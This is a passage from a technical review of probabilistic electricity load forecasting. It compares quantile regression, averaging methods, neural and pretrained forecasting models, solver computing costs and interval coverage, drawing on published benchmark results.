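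Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, say that forests and boosted trees did well in the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014) but scale poorly as the number of inputs grows. The competition had tracks for load, prices, wind and solar power, and required 99 quantiles per hour. The favourable results of Zhang and co-authors date from 2018, and the main neural network comparisons since then have left out forests, so it is still unknown how a well-tuned forest would compare with a current network on load.

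### Irish smart meters

Ben Taieb and colleagues used half-hourly records from the 3,639 households with no missing values in a smart-meter trial run by Ireland's energy regulator. The trial lasted from July 2009 to December 2010. They forecast demand up to 24 hours ahead for 1,000 individual households and for 100 totals, each the sum of 1,000 randomly chosen households. The models were trained on the first 12 months and tested on the remaining five or so.

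The boosted quantile model used the calendar, temperature, the previous six hours of load and loads from the previous two days. It had three rivals:

- the quantiles of all past loads;
- the quantiles of past loads at the same time of day;
- a normal distribution, with boosted additive models for both its mean and its variance.

The third competing model gives the most informative comparison, because it had the same inputs and similar curves and differed mainly in assuming a normal distribution. For single households, Ben Taieb and colleagues took the square root of load first, which keeps the forecasts from going negative.

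Quantile regression had the lowest CRPS for single households, and the normal model had the lowest for the totals. To find out why, Ben Taieb and colleagues split the score into two parts:

CRPS = E|Y − y| − ½E|Y − Y′|

Here y is the actual load, and Y and Y′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term measures how far the forecast distribution lies from the load, and the second improves the score as the distribution's spread grows. For single households, the normal model did better on the first term, but its distributions were so narrow that its total score was worse. For the totals, the quantile forecasts were wider than they needed to be.

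The quantile model's advantage over simple methods also depended on scale. For single households, it was barely better than the time-of-day quantiles beyond the first few half-hours, because recent load is little help in predicting, for example, when a family will cook dinner tomorrow. For the totals, recent load was useful, and the two methods that ignored it did much worse.

### Why adding up households favours the normal model

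Suppose a household's load at 18:00 follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 kW, so it is usually low and occasionally very high. The table compares the correct 90 percent interval with the interval from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Load | Correct interval | Normal interval |
|---|---|---|
| One household | 0.05 to 3.00 kW | −0.64 to 2.64 kW |
| 1,000 independent households | 948.6 to 1,052.6 kW | 948.0 to 1,052.0 kW |

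For one household, the normal interval starts below zero, and load exceeds the interval's upper limit 7 percent of the time instead of 5. For 1,000 households, the two intervals are almost the same because, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities is close to normal even if the quantities themselves are not. If each household's load has skewness s, the total load of n households has skewness s/√n. In the example, skewness falls from 2 for one household to 0.06 for 1,000.

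Once the shape is nearly normal, assuming it costs little, and the normal model's greater precision gives it the advantage over quantile regression.

The theorem does not apply to errors that households share, such as those from a wrong temperature forecast, so adding more homes doesn't make these errors normal. The Irish data contain little shared error because the meters apparently did not record heating or cooling and the models used measured temperatures. The German and French national errors described earlier come from millions of customers but were still far from a normal distribution with constant variance. The Irish result therefore supports a normal model with changing variance for a few thousand homes without electric heating, but not for grids in general.

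This result is also less certain than it would be with 100 independent test series, because any two of the series share about 275 households on average, and the test ran only from July to December.

### Quantile regression averaging

Quantile regression averaging starts from point forecasts that already exist. If m models forecast p₁ to pₘ for the same hour, the quantile is

Q(τ) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)p₁ + … + βₘ(τ)pₘ

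The forecaster estimates the coefficients from past forecasts and the loads that followed. Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron introduced the method for electricity prices in 2014, and the top two teams in the GEFCom2014 price track used variants of it. The method appeals to a utility that has spent years improving its point forecasts, because that work carries over to the intervals.

The price of this simplicity is that the intervals can respond only to the point forecasts. With a single forecast p, the width of a 90 percent interval is

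[β₀(0.95) − β₀(0.05)] + [β₁(0.95) − β₁(0.05)]p

An hour in spring and an hour in autumn with the same p get the same width, even if one is much harder to predict. Having several forecasts helps because the width can then also depend on how much they differ. The forecaster can also fit separate coefficients for each hour.

Two papers reported the first tests of Quantile Regression Averaging on load. *Probabilistic load forecasting via Quantile Regression Averaging of independent expert forecasts* (Hong, Maciejowska and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to forecasts by independent experts, using data from the load track of the 2012 competition. *Probabilistic load forecasting via Quantile Regression Averaging on sister forecasts* (Liu, Nowotarski and colleagues, 2015) combined "sister" forecasts, which come from models with a similar structure but different details, such as the choice of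 inputs. Tao Hong, a co-author of both papers, wrote in a blog post that the combination was "dominantly better" than the individual models' own probabilistic forecasts (Hong, 2015). A combination should at least beat the models it combines, so we learn little from this about how the method compares with a good quantile model fitted directly to weather and past load.

A later version combines quantile forecasts instead of point forecasts, using non-negative weights that sum to one. Hong (2018), in *Combining probabilistic load forecasts*, reports that it beat the benchmarks for both high-voltage and household loads.

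The restriction addresses a general problem with averaging, which is that good forecasts of the same load are highly correlated. Suppose two models have always agreed to within 0.1 GW. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then fit the past about as well as weights of 3 and −2. If the models forecast 42 and 43 GW on an unusual day, the equal weights give 42.5 GW, while the weights of 3 and −2 give 40 GW, which is below both forecasts.

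The factor version, which Maciejowska and colleagues tested on British data, uses principal component analysis to reduce the 32 point forecasts to a few uncorrelated factors, then runs the quantile regression on those. A single factor gave the best intervals. Since the 32 forecasts move together, that factor is probably close to their plain average. Across 48 half-hours and two confidence levels, the factor version and ordinary quantile regression averaging had better Winkler scores than the autoregression in all but 7 of 192 comparisons.

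The paper's abstract mentions good performance on load data, but every result in the paper is for electricity prices. It uses British load forecasts only as an input to the price models. Prices have spikes that load does not, so the size of the gain may be different for load forecasts.

### Neural networks and the Any-Quantile method

A neural network for quantile regression usually has one output for each level and minimises the pinball loss summed over all of them. Unlike the linear model, it can learn interactions and recurring patterns in the load history by itself, and it can train on many load series at once, but it needs more data and tuning. Training runs from different random starting points give different forecasts, so developers often average several networks. If a user later needs a level the network was not trained for, the forecaster has to interpolate or retrain the network.

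*Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand* (Smyl, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2024) removes the last limitation by making the level an input. For each training example, the method draws a random level q, feeds it to the network with the load history x, and computes the pinball loss at that level. After training, the network f(x, q) can forecast any quantile. If q is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected loss is half the CRPS, so training in effect minimises the CRPS.

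Smyl and colleagues built two versions. AQ-ESRNN combines exponential smoothing, which tracks the level and weekly pattern of load, with a recurrent network, which processes the history step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. AQ-NBEATS is a stack of simple blocks, each of which forecasts part of the load and passes the unexplained remainder to the next.

The accuracy of AQ-NBEATS depends on how the quantile level enters the network. When the level was supplied alongside unscaled loads in the thousands of megawatts, it had little effect on the output, and the CRPS was 285 instead of 211. Supplying the level only to the last block worked almost as well as supplying it to all of them (212.5 against 211.2), so most of the network's computation seems to be the same for every quantile.

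About 46 percent of the quantile levels that AQ-ESRNN samples fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 10 percent under uniform sampling. Its predicted quantiles can cross, so they need to be sorted. Without sorting, the CRPS is more than a third higher, though the median forecast hardly changes. This much crossing suggests that the raw outer quantiles may be unreliable, even if sorting improves the score.

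The test used hourly load from 35 European countries in 2018, with forecasts up to 48 hours ahead. No model had weather inputs. The table shows most of the results. The calibration gap is the average difference between a quantile's level and the share of loads at or below that quantile.

| Model | CRPS (% of mean load) | Error of point forecast (%) | Calibration gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
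| AQ-ESRNN | 1.72 | 2.32 | 1.6 |
| AQ-NBEATS | 1.84 | 2.47 | 2.1 |
| WaveNet | 2.52 | 3.39 | 8.6 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.64 | 3.48 | 2.7 |
| Transformer | 2.83 | 3.72 | 7.7 |
| Temporal fusion transformer | 2.92 | 3.96 | 4.3 |
| DeepAR | 2.97 | 3.95 | 7.1 |
| Simple neural network | 3.28 | 4.49 | 1.7 |
| Same day last week | 3.95 | 5.08 | 3.4 |

AQ-ESRNN's CRPS and point forecast error are both 32 percent lower than WaveNet's. For every model in the table, the CRPS is between 0.73 and 0.78 times the point forecast error. So the new models seem to be more accurate mainly because they forecast the middle of the distribution better, and much less because of how they handle its spread. The simple neural network, however, is almost as well calibrated as AQ-ESRNN, though its error is nearly twice as large. At confidence levels of 98 and 99.8 percent, intervals were often too narrow, including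 those of the new models.

The large lead probably overstates the value of the method. The rival networks were used "out-of-the-box" from a software library, while Smyl and colleagues tuned their own models and took the median of eight trained copies. When they replaced AQ-ESRNN's specialised recurrent cell with a standard one from the 1990s, its CRPS rose by only 4 percent and was still 30 percent below WaveNet's. The specialised cell therefore accounts for little of the lead, much of which may come from the seasonal preprocessing, tuning and averaging.

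The validation dates are also a concern, because the paper gives a period that runs to the end of 2018 and so includes the whole test year. The 2018 may be a misprint for 2017. If it is not, the final models, which were retrained on the validation data, had already trained on the loads they were forecasting.

### A transformer and a state-space model from 2026

Transformers use a mechanism called attention to weight each part of the load history. Debnath and Mia's version adds randomness to the network's connections, weights and attention. It produces 100 forecasts with different random draws, and these forecasts should vary more when conditions are unlike the training data. The network outputs seven quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95, and a final step adjusts them to match the frequencies observed in separate data.

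The test covered PJM (a large grid in the eastern United States), Texas, Germany, France and Great Britain in 2022 and 2023. The day-ahead results for PJM follow.

| Model | Training loss | Point error (MW) | CRPS | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian transformer | Includes pinball | 1,573 | 0.0289 | 90.4% |
| Five transformers | Squared error | 1,589 | 0.0312 | 89.2% |
| Transformer with conformal intervals | Squared error | 1,634 | 0.0328 | 90.1% |
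| Recurrent network | Pinball | 1,698 | 0.0351 | 87.6% |
| Single transformer | Squared error | 1,621 | 0.0387 | 83.1% |

Conformal intervals take their width from the model's errors on separate data. In this study, unlike the European one, most of the gain comes from the spread of the forecasts, since the Bayesian transformer's point error is only 3 percent lower than the single transformer's, while its CRPS is 25 percent lower. But the single transformer was trained only to forecast the mean, so it was bound to do badly on CRPS, which measures the accuracy of the whole forecast distribution.

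Debnath and Mia did not compare their model with an ordinary transformer trained on pinball loss. They added their components one at a time, and the quantile outputs reduced the CRPS by only 1 percent. But they added those outputs after the three sources of randomness, so the result doesn't show how much pinball loss alone would have improved the plain model.

Some of the other figures are hard to accept as they stand. The ensemble's intervals come from the spread of five point forecasts. Even if the actual load varied only as much as the forecasts, it would fall within their range only two times in three, yet the reported coverage is 89.2 percent. The paper also presents the Texas winter storm of February 2021 as test data, with 88.9 percent coverage for the Bayesian model, but its own schedule places that month in the period used to fit the final adjustment. The results for later heatwaves,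 which do not have this problem, show average coverage over the five grids of 89.6 percent for the Bayesian model and 76.3 percent for the recurrent network.

A state-space model processes the history step by step and keeps a compressed summary of it, so its computation grows only linearly with the history's length. *SPECTRA* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first splits the load history into a smooth, periodic part and a rapidly varying remainder. The state-space model processes the smooth part, which mainly determines the centre of the forecast. The remainder helps set each quantile's distance from the centre. This design keeps lower quantiles below the centre and upper quantiles above it, but two upper quantiles can still cross.

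Ye and colleagues compared the model with eight neural models, each trained on pinball loss or adapted to output the same 99 quantiles. In the table, short horizons are 12 to 36 hours and long horizons are 72 to 168 hours.

| Load data | Horizon | SPECTRA's CRPS | Best rival's CRPS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 321 electricity customers | Short | 0.150 | 0.169 | 11% |
| 321 electricity customers | Long | 0.187 | 0.197 | 5% |
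| 59 series from Open Power System Data | Short | 0.107 | 0.134 | 20% |
| 59 series from Open Power System Data | Long | 0.162 | 0.184 | 12% |
| GEFCom2014 | Short | 0.166 | 0.172 | 3% |
| GEFCom2014 | Long | 0.253 | 0.254 | 0.4% |

These scores are probably relative to standardised loads rather than percentages of demand, so they aren't comparable with the European results. On the competition data, SPECTRA's lead at long horizons is too small to matter.

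Every model used the same learning rate and at most ten passes through the training data. A learning rate that suits one network can work badly for another, so the models were not equally well tuned. DeepAR's score on the Open Power System loads, 0.480, is more than four times SPECTRA's. This gap looks more like the result of failed training than a real limit of DeepAR.

### Pretrained time-series models

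A pretrained time-series model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of series from many fields. It can forecast a new series from that series' recent history without further training, which is known as zero-shot forecasting. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) describes the evidence for transformers and pretrained models as mixed. It cites studies in which simple linear models beat many transformers on data with strong seasonal patterns, which load also has.

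*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, October 2026) compares four pretrained models with four networks trained from scratch. The models forecast demand a day ahead for New England, California and an unnamed North American utility, with about three and a half years of training data for each. The utility's data date from 1987 to 1991 but give the clearest comparison, because temperature is the only weather input. The table shows the average percentage error. In the last column, the temperature inputs contain random errors as large as those of a simple statistical temperature forecast.

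| Model | Pretrained | No future temperature | Exact temperature | Noisy temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, with extra training | Yes | 2.69 | 1.99 | 2.58 |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | Yes | 2.86 | 2.31 | 2.62 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Yes | 3.06 | – | – |
| TimesNet | No | 3.14 | 2.24 | 2.47 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Yes | 3.38 | – | – |
| Informer | No | 3.64 | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| TiRex | Yes | 3.73 | – | – |
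| DLinear | No | 4.18 | – | – |
| PatchTST | No | 4.21 | – | – |

When the models had no future temperatures as input, Chronos-2 was the most accurate on all three datasets, even though it takes only minutes to set up and had no training on local load. However, the comparison favours the pretrained models in one respect. Kaljevic and colleagues tried histories from 256 hours up to the maximum for each pretrained model, as much as 16,384 hours, and kept the best, while the other networks always had 168 hours.

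With noisy temperatures, TimesNet overtook Chronos-2. In California, Chronos-2 did worse with noisy future inputs than with none (2.60 against 2.55 percent after extra training, and 3.25 against 2.72 percent without it). Kaljevic and colleagues added the noise only when forecasting, so the trained models had learned to rely heavily on these inputs when their values were exact. The noise was also independent from hour to hour, whereas real weather forecasts tend to be too warm or too cold for hours at a time. The New England figures also need caution because the future inputs there include the grid operator's own load forecast.

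The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. In *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, ChandraMohan (2026) tested Chronos-2 and the related Chronos-Bolt against two benchmarks on eight load series in November 2026. The first benchmark repeated last week's load. The second used whichever of four simple rules had done best in an earlier six-week period. These rules included repeating yesterday's load and blending yesterday's load with last week's.

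| Horizon | Model | Median gain over last week's load | Median gain over the selected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Chronos-Bolt | 36.1% | 18.4% |
| 24 hours | Chronos-2 | 39.0% | 23.4% |
| 168 hours | Chronos-Bolt | 17.3% | 11.9% |
| 168 hours | Chronos-2 | 18.7% | 15.3% |

For day-ahead forecasts, Chronos-Bolt's apparent gain is halved when the same forecasts are compared with the better benchmark. In one zone of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, the gain fell from 41.0 to 10.5 percent. ChandraMohan also warns that the pretraining data may include some of the Portuguese loads in the test. Kaljevic and colleagues checked the developers' published lists of pretraining data and found none of the datasets used in their own study.

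Both studies scored only point forecasts, so neither tested how good the models' intervals are. Of the four pretrained models that Kaljevic and colleagues used, three output only quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so their widest interval is 80 percent. Chronos-2 covers 0.01 to 0.99. Zero-shot forecasting also needs enough history as input, as *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) points out, so a newly connected building may be a poor candidate.

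### What drives accuracy

Aggregation affects accuracy far more than any other factor, including the choice of model. In the example with exponential loads, the standard deviation is 100 percent of the mean for one household and 3 percent for 1,000 independent households. However, forecasters can rarely choose the level of aggregation.

Weather inputs look like the most valuable thing a forecaster can change. For the North American utility, exact future temperatures reduced TimesNet's error by 29 percent. Switching from TimesNet to the best version of Chronos-2, with no future temperatures for either, reduced it by 14 percent. Operators don't have exact future temperatures, but noisy ones still reduced the error by 21 percent for TimesNet, compared with only 4 percent for the retrained Chronos-2. How well a model uses imperfect weather forecasts can therefore matter more than its accuracy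 without them. These are point errors at one utility, and the effect on the outer quantiles could differ.

There is less evidence on training length. ChandraMohan also trained ridge regressions and boosted trees on 28 or 84 days of local load. These models were less accurate than the selected simple rule in 22 of 26 week-ahead cases, excluding one meter whose load repeats almost exactly every week. This is unsurprising, because even 84 days of data contain at most one season and few holidays. The result suggests that a pretrained model is most useful where local history is too short to train any other model but long enough to serve as input.

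The differences in accuracy between model classes are probably smaller than those in the published tables. Developers have little reason to tune rival models as carefully as their own. Of the four recent comparisons of many models, only the European one included a simple seasonal forecast, and it used last week's load, the benchmark that made the Chronos models look better than they were. None included a linear quantile regression with good weather inputs, although such models came close to the best in the 2017 competition.

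For a grid operator that already has a well-tuned linear or additive model, better temperature forecasts are a safer investment than a new neural network. A pretrained model is still worth running alongside the existing one, since it takes little effort to try and its forecast can be another input to quantile regression averaging.

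## What the models cost to compute

A utility that forecasts 99 quantile levels for each of 24 hours in 10 zones, with a separate model for each combination, has to fit 24 × 99 × 10 = 23,760 models, and again at every refit. Actual forecasts have used similar numbers. *Density forecasting for long-term electricity demand in South Africa using quantile regression* forecasts 99 levels for every hour, and Ziel's competition entry covered 24 hours and 10 series, though only at nine levels.

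The time needed to fit the models depends mainly on the solver. In a benchmark from *Fast Algorithms for the Quantile Regression Process*, fitting 99 quantile levels to 5,000 observations with 20 inputs took 49 seconds with the simplex method built into the statistics package Stata, and 2.9 seconds with a faster procedure that gives the same estimates. At those speeds, fitting 240 combinations of hour and zone on one processor would take 3.3 hours with the simplex method and 12 minutes with the faster procedure. These times are rough guides because the benchmark used simulated wages rather than electricity loads.

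### Training, tuning and forecasting

Tuning is the search for settings that the fit doesn't determine, such as which inputs to include or how smooth a curve should be. If the forecaster tries 20 settings on each of five validation periods, the number of fits rises from 23,760 to 2.4 million, and the computing time rises from 12 minutes to 20 hours.

Once a linear model is fitted, forecasting with it takes very little computation. With 46 coefficients, as in Ziel's regressions, each quantile takes 46 multiplications, so all 23,760 quantiles take about 1.1 million, which a computer can do in milliseconds. Other models can need much more computation to forecast. Debnath and Mia's transformer, for example, produces 100 forecasts, each with different random draws.

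A day-ahead forecaster issues one set of forecasts a day and has hours to refit, so tuning is the step most likely to take too long. An operator who updates the forecast every five minutes needs 288 sets a day, each within seconds, so forecasting time matters most. The operator can still refit overnight, because only the inputs, such as the latest load, have to change during the day.

### Simplex and interior point solvers

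The simplex method starts at one corner of the linear programme's permitted region. Each corner is a fit through p observations. At each step, the method replaces one of these observations to move to a neighbouring corner with a lower loss, and it stops when no neighbour has a lower loss. An interior point method starts inside the region and adds a penalty that keeps it away from the boundary. It takes Newton steps, each of which requires solving a set of linear equations, and approaches the best corner as the penalty weakens.

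In theory, simplex computation grows with the square of the number of observations. Interior point computation grows only slightly faster than the number of observations, but with the cube of the number of inputs. In benchmarks, the time for a single median fit grew more slowly than these theoretical rates.

| Inputs | Solver | 1,000 observations | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
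| 8 | Simplex | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1.35 | 16.8 |
| 8 | Interior point | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 13.0 |
| 8 | Interior point with preprocessing | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 5.1 |
| 76 | Simplex | 0.43 | 2.14 | 37.8 | 622 |
| 76 | Interior point | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.93 | 20.8 |
| 76 | Interior point with preprocessing | 0.11 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 17.6 |

With 500,000 observations, going from 8 to 76 inputs multiplies the simplex time by 37 and the interior point time by only 1.6. The cubic growth must begin at larger numbers of inputs.

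Computing time also depends on the solver. Koenker's blog post *Ford vs. Ferrari* (2019) reports that the simplex solver in the R package quantreg was faster than the commercial solver Mosek on problems with 1,000 observations. With 97,367 observations and five inputs, the simplex solver took 7.3 seconds, while Mosek and the package's two interior point solvers took between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

Preprocessing shrinks the problem before the solver starts. Portnoy and Koenker (1997), in *The Gaussian Hare and the Laplacian Tortoise*, combined it with an interior point method and showed that quantile regression could compete with least squares in speed at every problem size. Preprocessing works because moving most observations further from the line doesn't change the fit. With 50,000 observations and 20 inputs, the procedure first fits a sample of 10,000. It then keeps the 8,000 observations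 nearest to this fit and merges the rest into two artificial points, one far above the line and one far below. After solving the smaller problem, it checks whether any merged observations are on the wrong side of the new line, and repeats the calculation if too many are.

Hourly load models are usually too small for preprocessing to help. In Ziel's model, which has 46 coefficients, the preliminary sample alone would contain about 3,100 of the 3,742 days. SAS's software manual, *The QUANTREG Procedure*, recommends simplex for fewer than 5,000 observations and 50 variables, and Ziel's regressions fall within both limits. The choice of solver matters more when the forecaster pools all hours in one model, which gives 87,600 observations in ten years, or fits one model to thousands of smart meters.

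### Smoothing the corner of the pinball loss

Very large problems need gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the coefficients in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. These methods tend to overshoot the minimum of the pinball loss because its slope doesn't flatten near the corner.

*Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2020) analyses a remedy called conquer, which replaces the loss at each point with a weighted average of the loss nearby. Observations close to the fit then count as partly above it and partly below. With equal weights over 0.5 GW on either side, a load 0.25 GW above the fit counts as one quarter below. The smoothed loss is still convex, so a gradient method cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the lowest. An older kind of smoothing did not keep the loss convex and was slow at extreme quantile levels.

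The averaging width has to be small, since too much smoothing shifts the estimated quantile. Moderate smoothing can improve the estimate because nearby observations contribute more information. In simulations with 20 observations per input, conquer estimated the coefficients more accurately than standard quantile regression in every scenario, most clearly at high and low quantile levels.

He et al. show the times for single fits in charts, but they give numbers for computing confidence intervals around the coefficients, which takes hundreds of refits. With 4,000 observations and 100 inputs, conquer took less than 10 seconds, while two standard resampling methods took up to 200 seconds.

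Later methods are faster still. *Quantile regression with generalized multiquadric loss function* (2025) smooths the corner with a different formula, and reports less computing time than conquer with similar errors when there are more than 500 inputs. *Finite-Sample Distribution Theory and Efficient Large-Scale Inference for Online Quantile Regression* (2026) describes an online method that updates the coefficients as data arrive instead of processing the full dataset at every step. On large samples, this method was more than 100 times faster than both conquer and a standard solver. An hourly model for one zone does not need this speed, but a year of half-hourly readings from the 3,639 Irish households contains 64 million observations. He and colleagues warn that with 2 million observations and 920 inputs, an interior point solver may run out of memory on a personal computer.

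### Tuning a penalised model

With many inputs, forecasters often add a penalty that shrinks coefficients or removes inputs, and they have to choose its strength by trial. Here too the choice of solver can greatly affect computing time. *Adaptive Sparse Group Lasso Penalized Quantile Regression via Dual ADMM* (2026) compares three solvers for a penalty that keeps or drops whole groups of inputs. In simulations with normal errors, one solver took 1.66 to 6.54 seconds, another 0.14 to 0.21 seconds and the third at most 0.02 seconds, with similar mean absolute errors. Stopping the search early also saves time. In *A Pathwise Coordinate Descent Algorithm for LASSO Penalized Quantile Regression* (2025), a stopping rule cut a linear programming solver's time from 3,194 to 1,141 seconds.

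Additive models need a penalty on the wiggliness of every curve. Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *Fast calibrated additive quantile regression*, developed a way to choose these penalties automatically. Two of them had entered the 2014 forecasting competition and found no existing software that met their needs. For an error u, the load minus the fitted quantile, their smoothed loss is

(τ − 1)u/σ + λ ln(1 + exp(u/(λσ)))

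The product λσ sets the width of the rounded corner, and a smaller σ gives the data more weight against the penalties. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the pinball loss divided by σ. If the errors are independent of the inputs, the best width is approximately

λσ = [9df/(π⁴nf′²)]^(1/3)

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of coefficients, f is the density of the errors at the quantile and f′ is the slope of that density. Eight times as much data halves the width.

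The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit one additive model with normal errors, and use its residuals to set the width of the corner. This fit serves every quantile level.
2. For a trial value of σ, find the coefficients by repeated weighted least squares, and the penalties by Newton's method.
3. Estimate the uncertainty of the fitted quantile in two ways, one of which treats the smoothed loss as a true description of the errors and one of which does not.
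4. Change σ and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the two estimates agree as closely as possible.

"Calibrated" in the title refers to the uncertainty of the fitted curve, so the forecaster still has to test the coverage of prediction intervals on held-out data.

Fasiolo and colleagues measured accuracy and computing time on simulated data, where they knew the true quantiles. They compared their method with boosting that uses the ordinary pinball loss. The time reported for boosting is the time spent choosing the number of rounds.

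| Level | Observations | Error, smoothed loss | Error, boosting | Time, smoothed loss | Time, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.321 | 1.4 s | 134 s |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 11 s | 150 s |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.274 | 0.369 | 3.5 s | 36 min |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.107 | 20 s | 30 min |

More data nearly eliminates the gain in accuracy but not the gain in speed. Boosting is slowest at extreme levels because it needs many more rounds there.

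They also tested the method on load data from the 2014 competition, Britain and France, with 20 levels from 0.05 to 0.95 and weekly refits. They modelled only one half-hour of the day to limit computation. The smoothed method had a lower pinball loss than boosting on all three datasets. It also beat the two-step method that won the competition's load track, including on the competition's data. Most of the smoothed method's quantiles were better than those of an additive model with normal errors, though in Britain it was hard to improve on that model with any quantile method around the 0.7 level. The paper plots these losses but does not tabulate them. The inputs include the previous day's load and, apparently, measured temperatures, so the test is a better guide to the ranking of the methods than to their accuracy in daily use.

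On the competition data, calibrating the smoothed method took about 2 seconds per level. Letting the smoothing vary with the inputs added 20 seconds, once for all levels. Tuning the boosted model took 80 to 800 seconds per level if the forecaster knew when to stop, and about 1,450 seconds otherwise. On one processor, 20 levels for all 48 half-hours would take about 48 minutes with the varying smoothing and 16 days with boosting at 1,450 seconds per level.

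### A day-ahead model for Australia

Li, Hurn and Clements (2017), in *Forecasting quantiles of day-ahead electricity load*, propose what they call a computationally efficient method and apply it to Australia's National Electricity Market. According to the abstract, the method "performs competitively" with one industry standard and two recent quantile methods, and inputs are easy to add. The abstract gives neither run times nor scores, so it doesn't show how much time the method saves or whether it is less accurate as a result.

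The paper's keywords include Bayesian quantile regression, but that would not explain the speed on its own. Fasiolo and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods that rely on random simulation are much slower than direct optimisation. The speed more likely comes from the structure of the authors' earlier point forecast model, described in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity load using a multiple equation time series approach* (Clements, Hurn and Li, 2015). They fitted several equations by repeated ordinary least squares. Each fit has an exact formula, so adding an input takes little extra computation. They report that this simple model could match or outperform more complex nonlinear ones, largely because it made good use of past values.

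### One model per level or one for all levels

The computing time for separate models grows with the number of levels. An operator who needs only a 90 percent interval has two levels, which means 480 fits for 24 hours and 10 zones. Even with the slow simplex method, at about half a second per fit, that takes about four minutes, so a single model for all levels would save very little time.

A single model is more attractive when there are 99 levels to forecast. A quantile regression forest, such as the one in the 2018 quantile-determination study, gives every level from one fit, and so does an Any-Quantile network, but one set of tuning choices then has to suit both the median and the extremes. An additive model with normal errors also gives every level from one fit, but Fasiolo and colleagues found it less accurate at most levels of load than separate quantile fits, which took only seconds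 each.

### Savings that cost little accuracy

Separate models can run in parallel without affecting the estimates. On 16 processors, the 3.3 hours from the opening example would fall to about 12 minutes. Fitting all the levels together to prevent crossing reduces this advantage.

A warm start begins a fit from an existing solution. A linear quantile fit is a convex problem, so the starting point affects the time but not the minimum loss. Fasiolo and colleagues note that each weekly refit can start from the previous week's solution. In preprocessing, the fit at one level can also replace the preliminary sample for the next. It gives a better guess of which observations lie above the line, so the solver needs to keep only 3,000 of 50,000 observations instead of 8,000. This procedure took 2.9 seconds in the opening example. It has to work through the levels in order, but different hours and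 zones can still run in parallel.

A one-step method fits the median exactly, then estimates the coefficients at each neighbouring level with a single Newton step instead of solving another linear programme. The table gives times for 99 levels and 20 inputs, and compares the average absolute error of the coefficients with that of exact fits.

| Observations | Simplex | Fastest exact method | One-step method | Error of one-step method |
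|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.9 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s | 3.0% higher |
| 1,000 | 9.0 s | 0.9 s | 0.5 s | 1.5% higher |
| 5,000 | 49 s | 2.9 s | 1.0 s | 0.5% lower |
| 50,000 | 1,084 s | 31 s | 8.3 s | 1.9% higher |

With 500 observations, the one-step method failed to converge in 42 percent of runs. An exact method is therefore the better choice for a forecaster with a year or two of data for each hour of the day, and it is fast enough at that size.

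Interpolating between levels is also fairly accurate in the middle of the distribution. Fitting 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95 instead of 99 cuts the number of fits by about four-fifths. For a normal distribution, linear interpolation between these levels is off by at most about 0.024 standard deviations, or 24 MW if the standard deviation is 1 GW.

### Savings that cost accuracy

Interpolation cannot estimate quantiles beyond the outermost fitted levels, so a forecaster who needs a 98 percent interval should fit the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles directly and reduce computation by fitting fewer central levels and interpolating the rest.

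Shortening the history saves little time and can make the estimates much less accurate. In the same benchmark, cutting the data from 5,000 to 1,000 observations saved about two seconds with the fastest exact method but made the average coefficient error 2.4 times as large. However, the benchmark used simulated data from a process that never changed. With real load, old observations may make the forecasts worse, so a shorter history can be the right choice.

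Refitting weekly instead of daily cuts the training computation to one seventh. The loss of accuracy depends on the length of the history and on how fast demand is changing. One new day adds less than 0.03 percent to Ziel's 3,742 training days, so a daily refit would barely move the coefficients. In a model trained on the last 84 days, one new day replaces more than 1 percent of the data, and a week replaces 8 percent. Fasiolo and colleagues compare methods only under a weekly schedule, so their results don't show how much accuracy daily refits would have gained.

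## Restoring coverage when demand changes

Regular refitting keeps a model's coefficients up to date, but it does not ensure that a 90 percent interval contains 90 percent of new loads. Coverage can fall short even if demand stays the same.

### Why coverage falls on new data

A model's interval limits depend partly on chance variation in the training data. In the simplest case, a forecaster uses the range from the lowest to the highest of 19 comparable loads. The range contains all 19, but a twentieth load from the same distribution has a 2 in 20 chance of being the lowest or highest of the 20, so coverage on new data is 90 percent. A neural network with thousands of coefficients can overfit much more. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) tested nominal 90 percent intervals on 11 datasets, none of which contained electricity loads. On average, quantile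 networks covered 88.5 percent and quantile forests covered 92.6 percent. They also cite work in which nominal 95 percent intervals from neural networks covered well below 50 percent under some settings.

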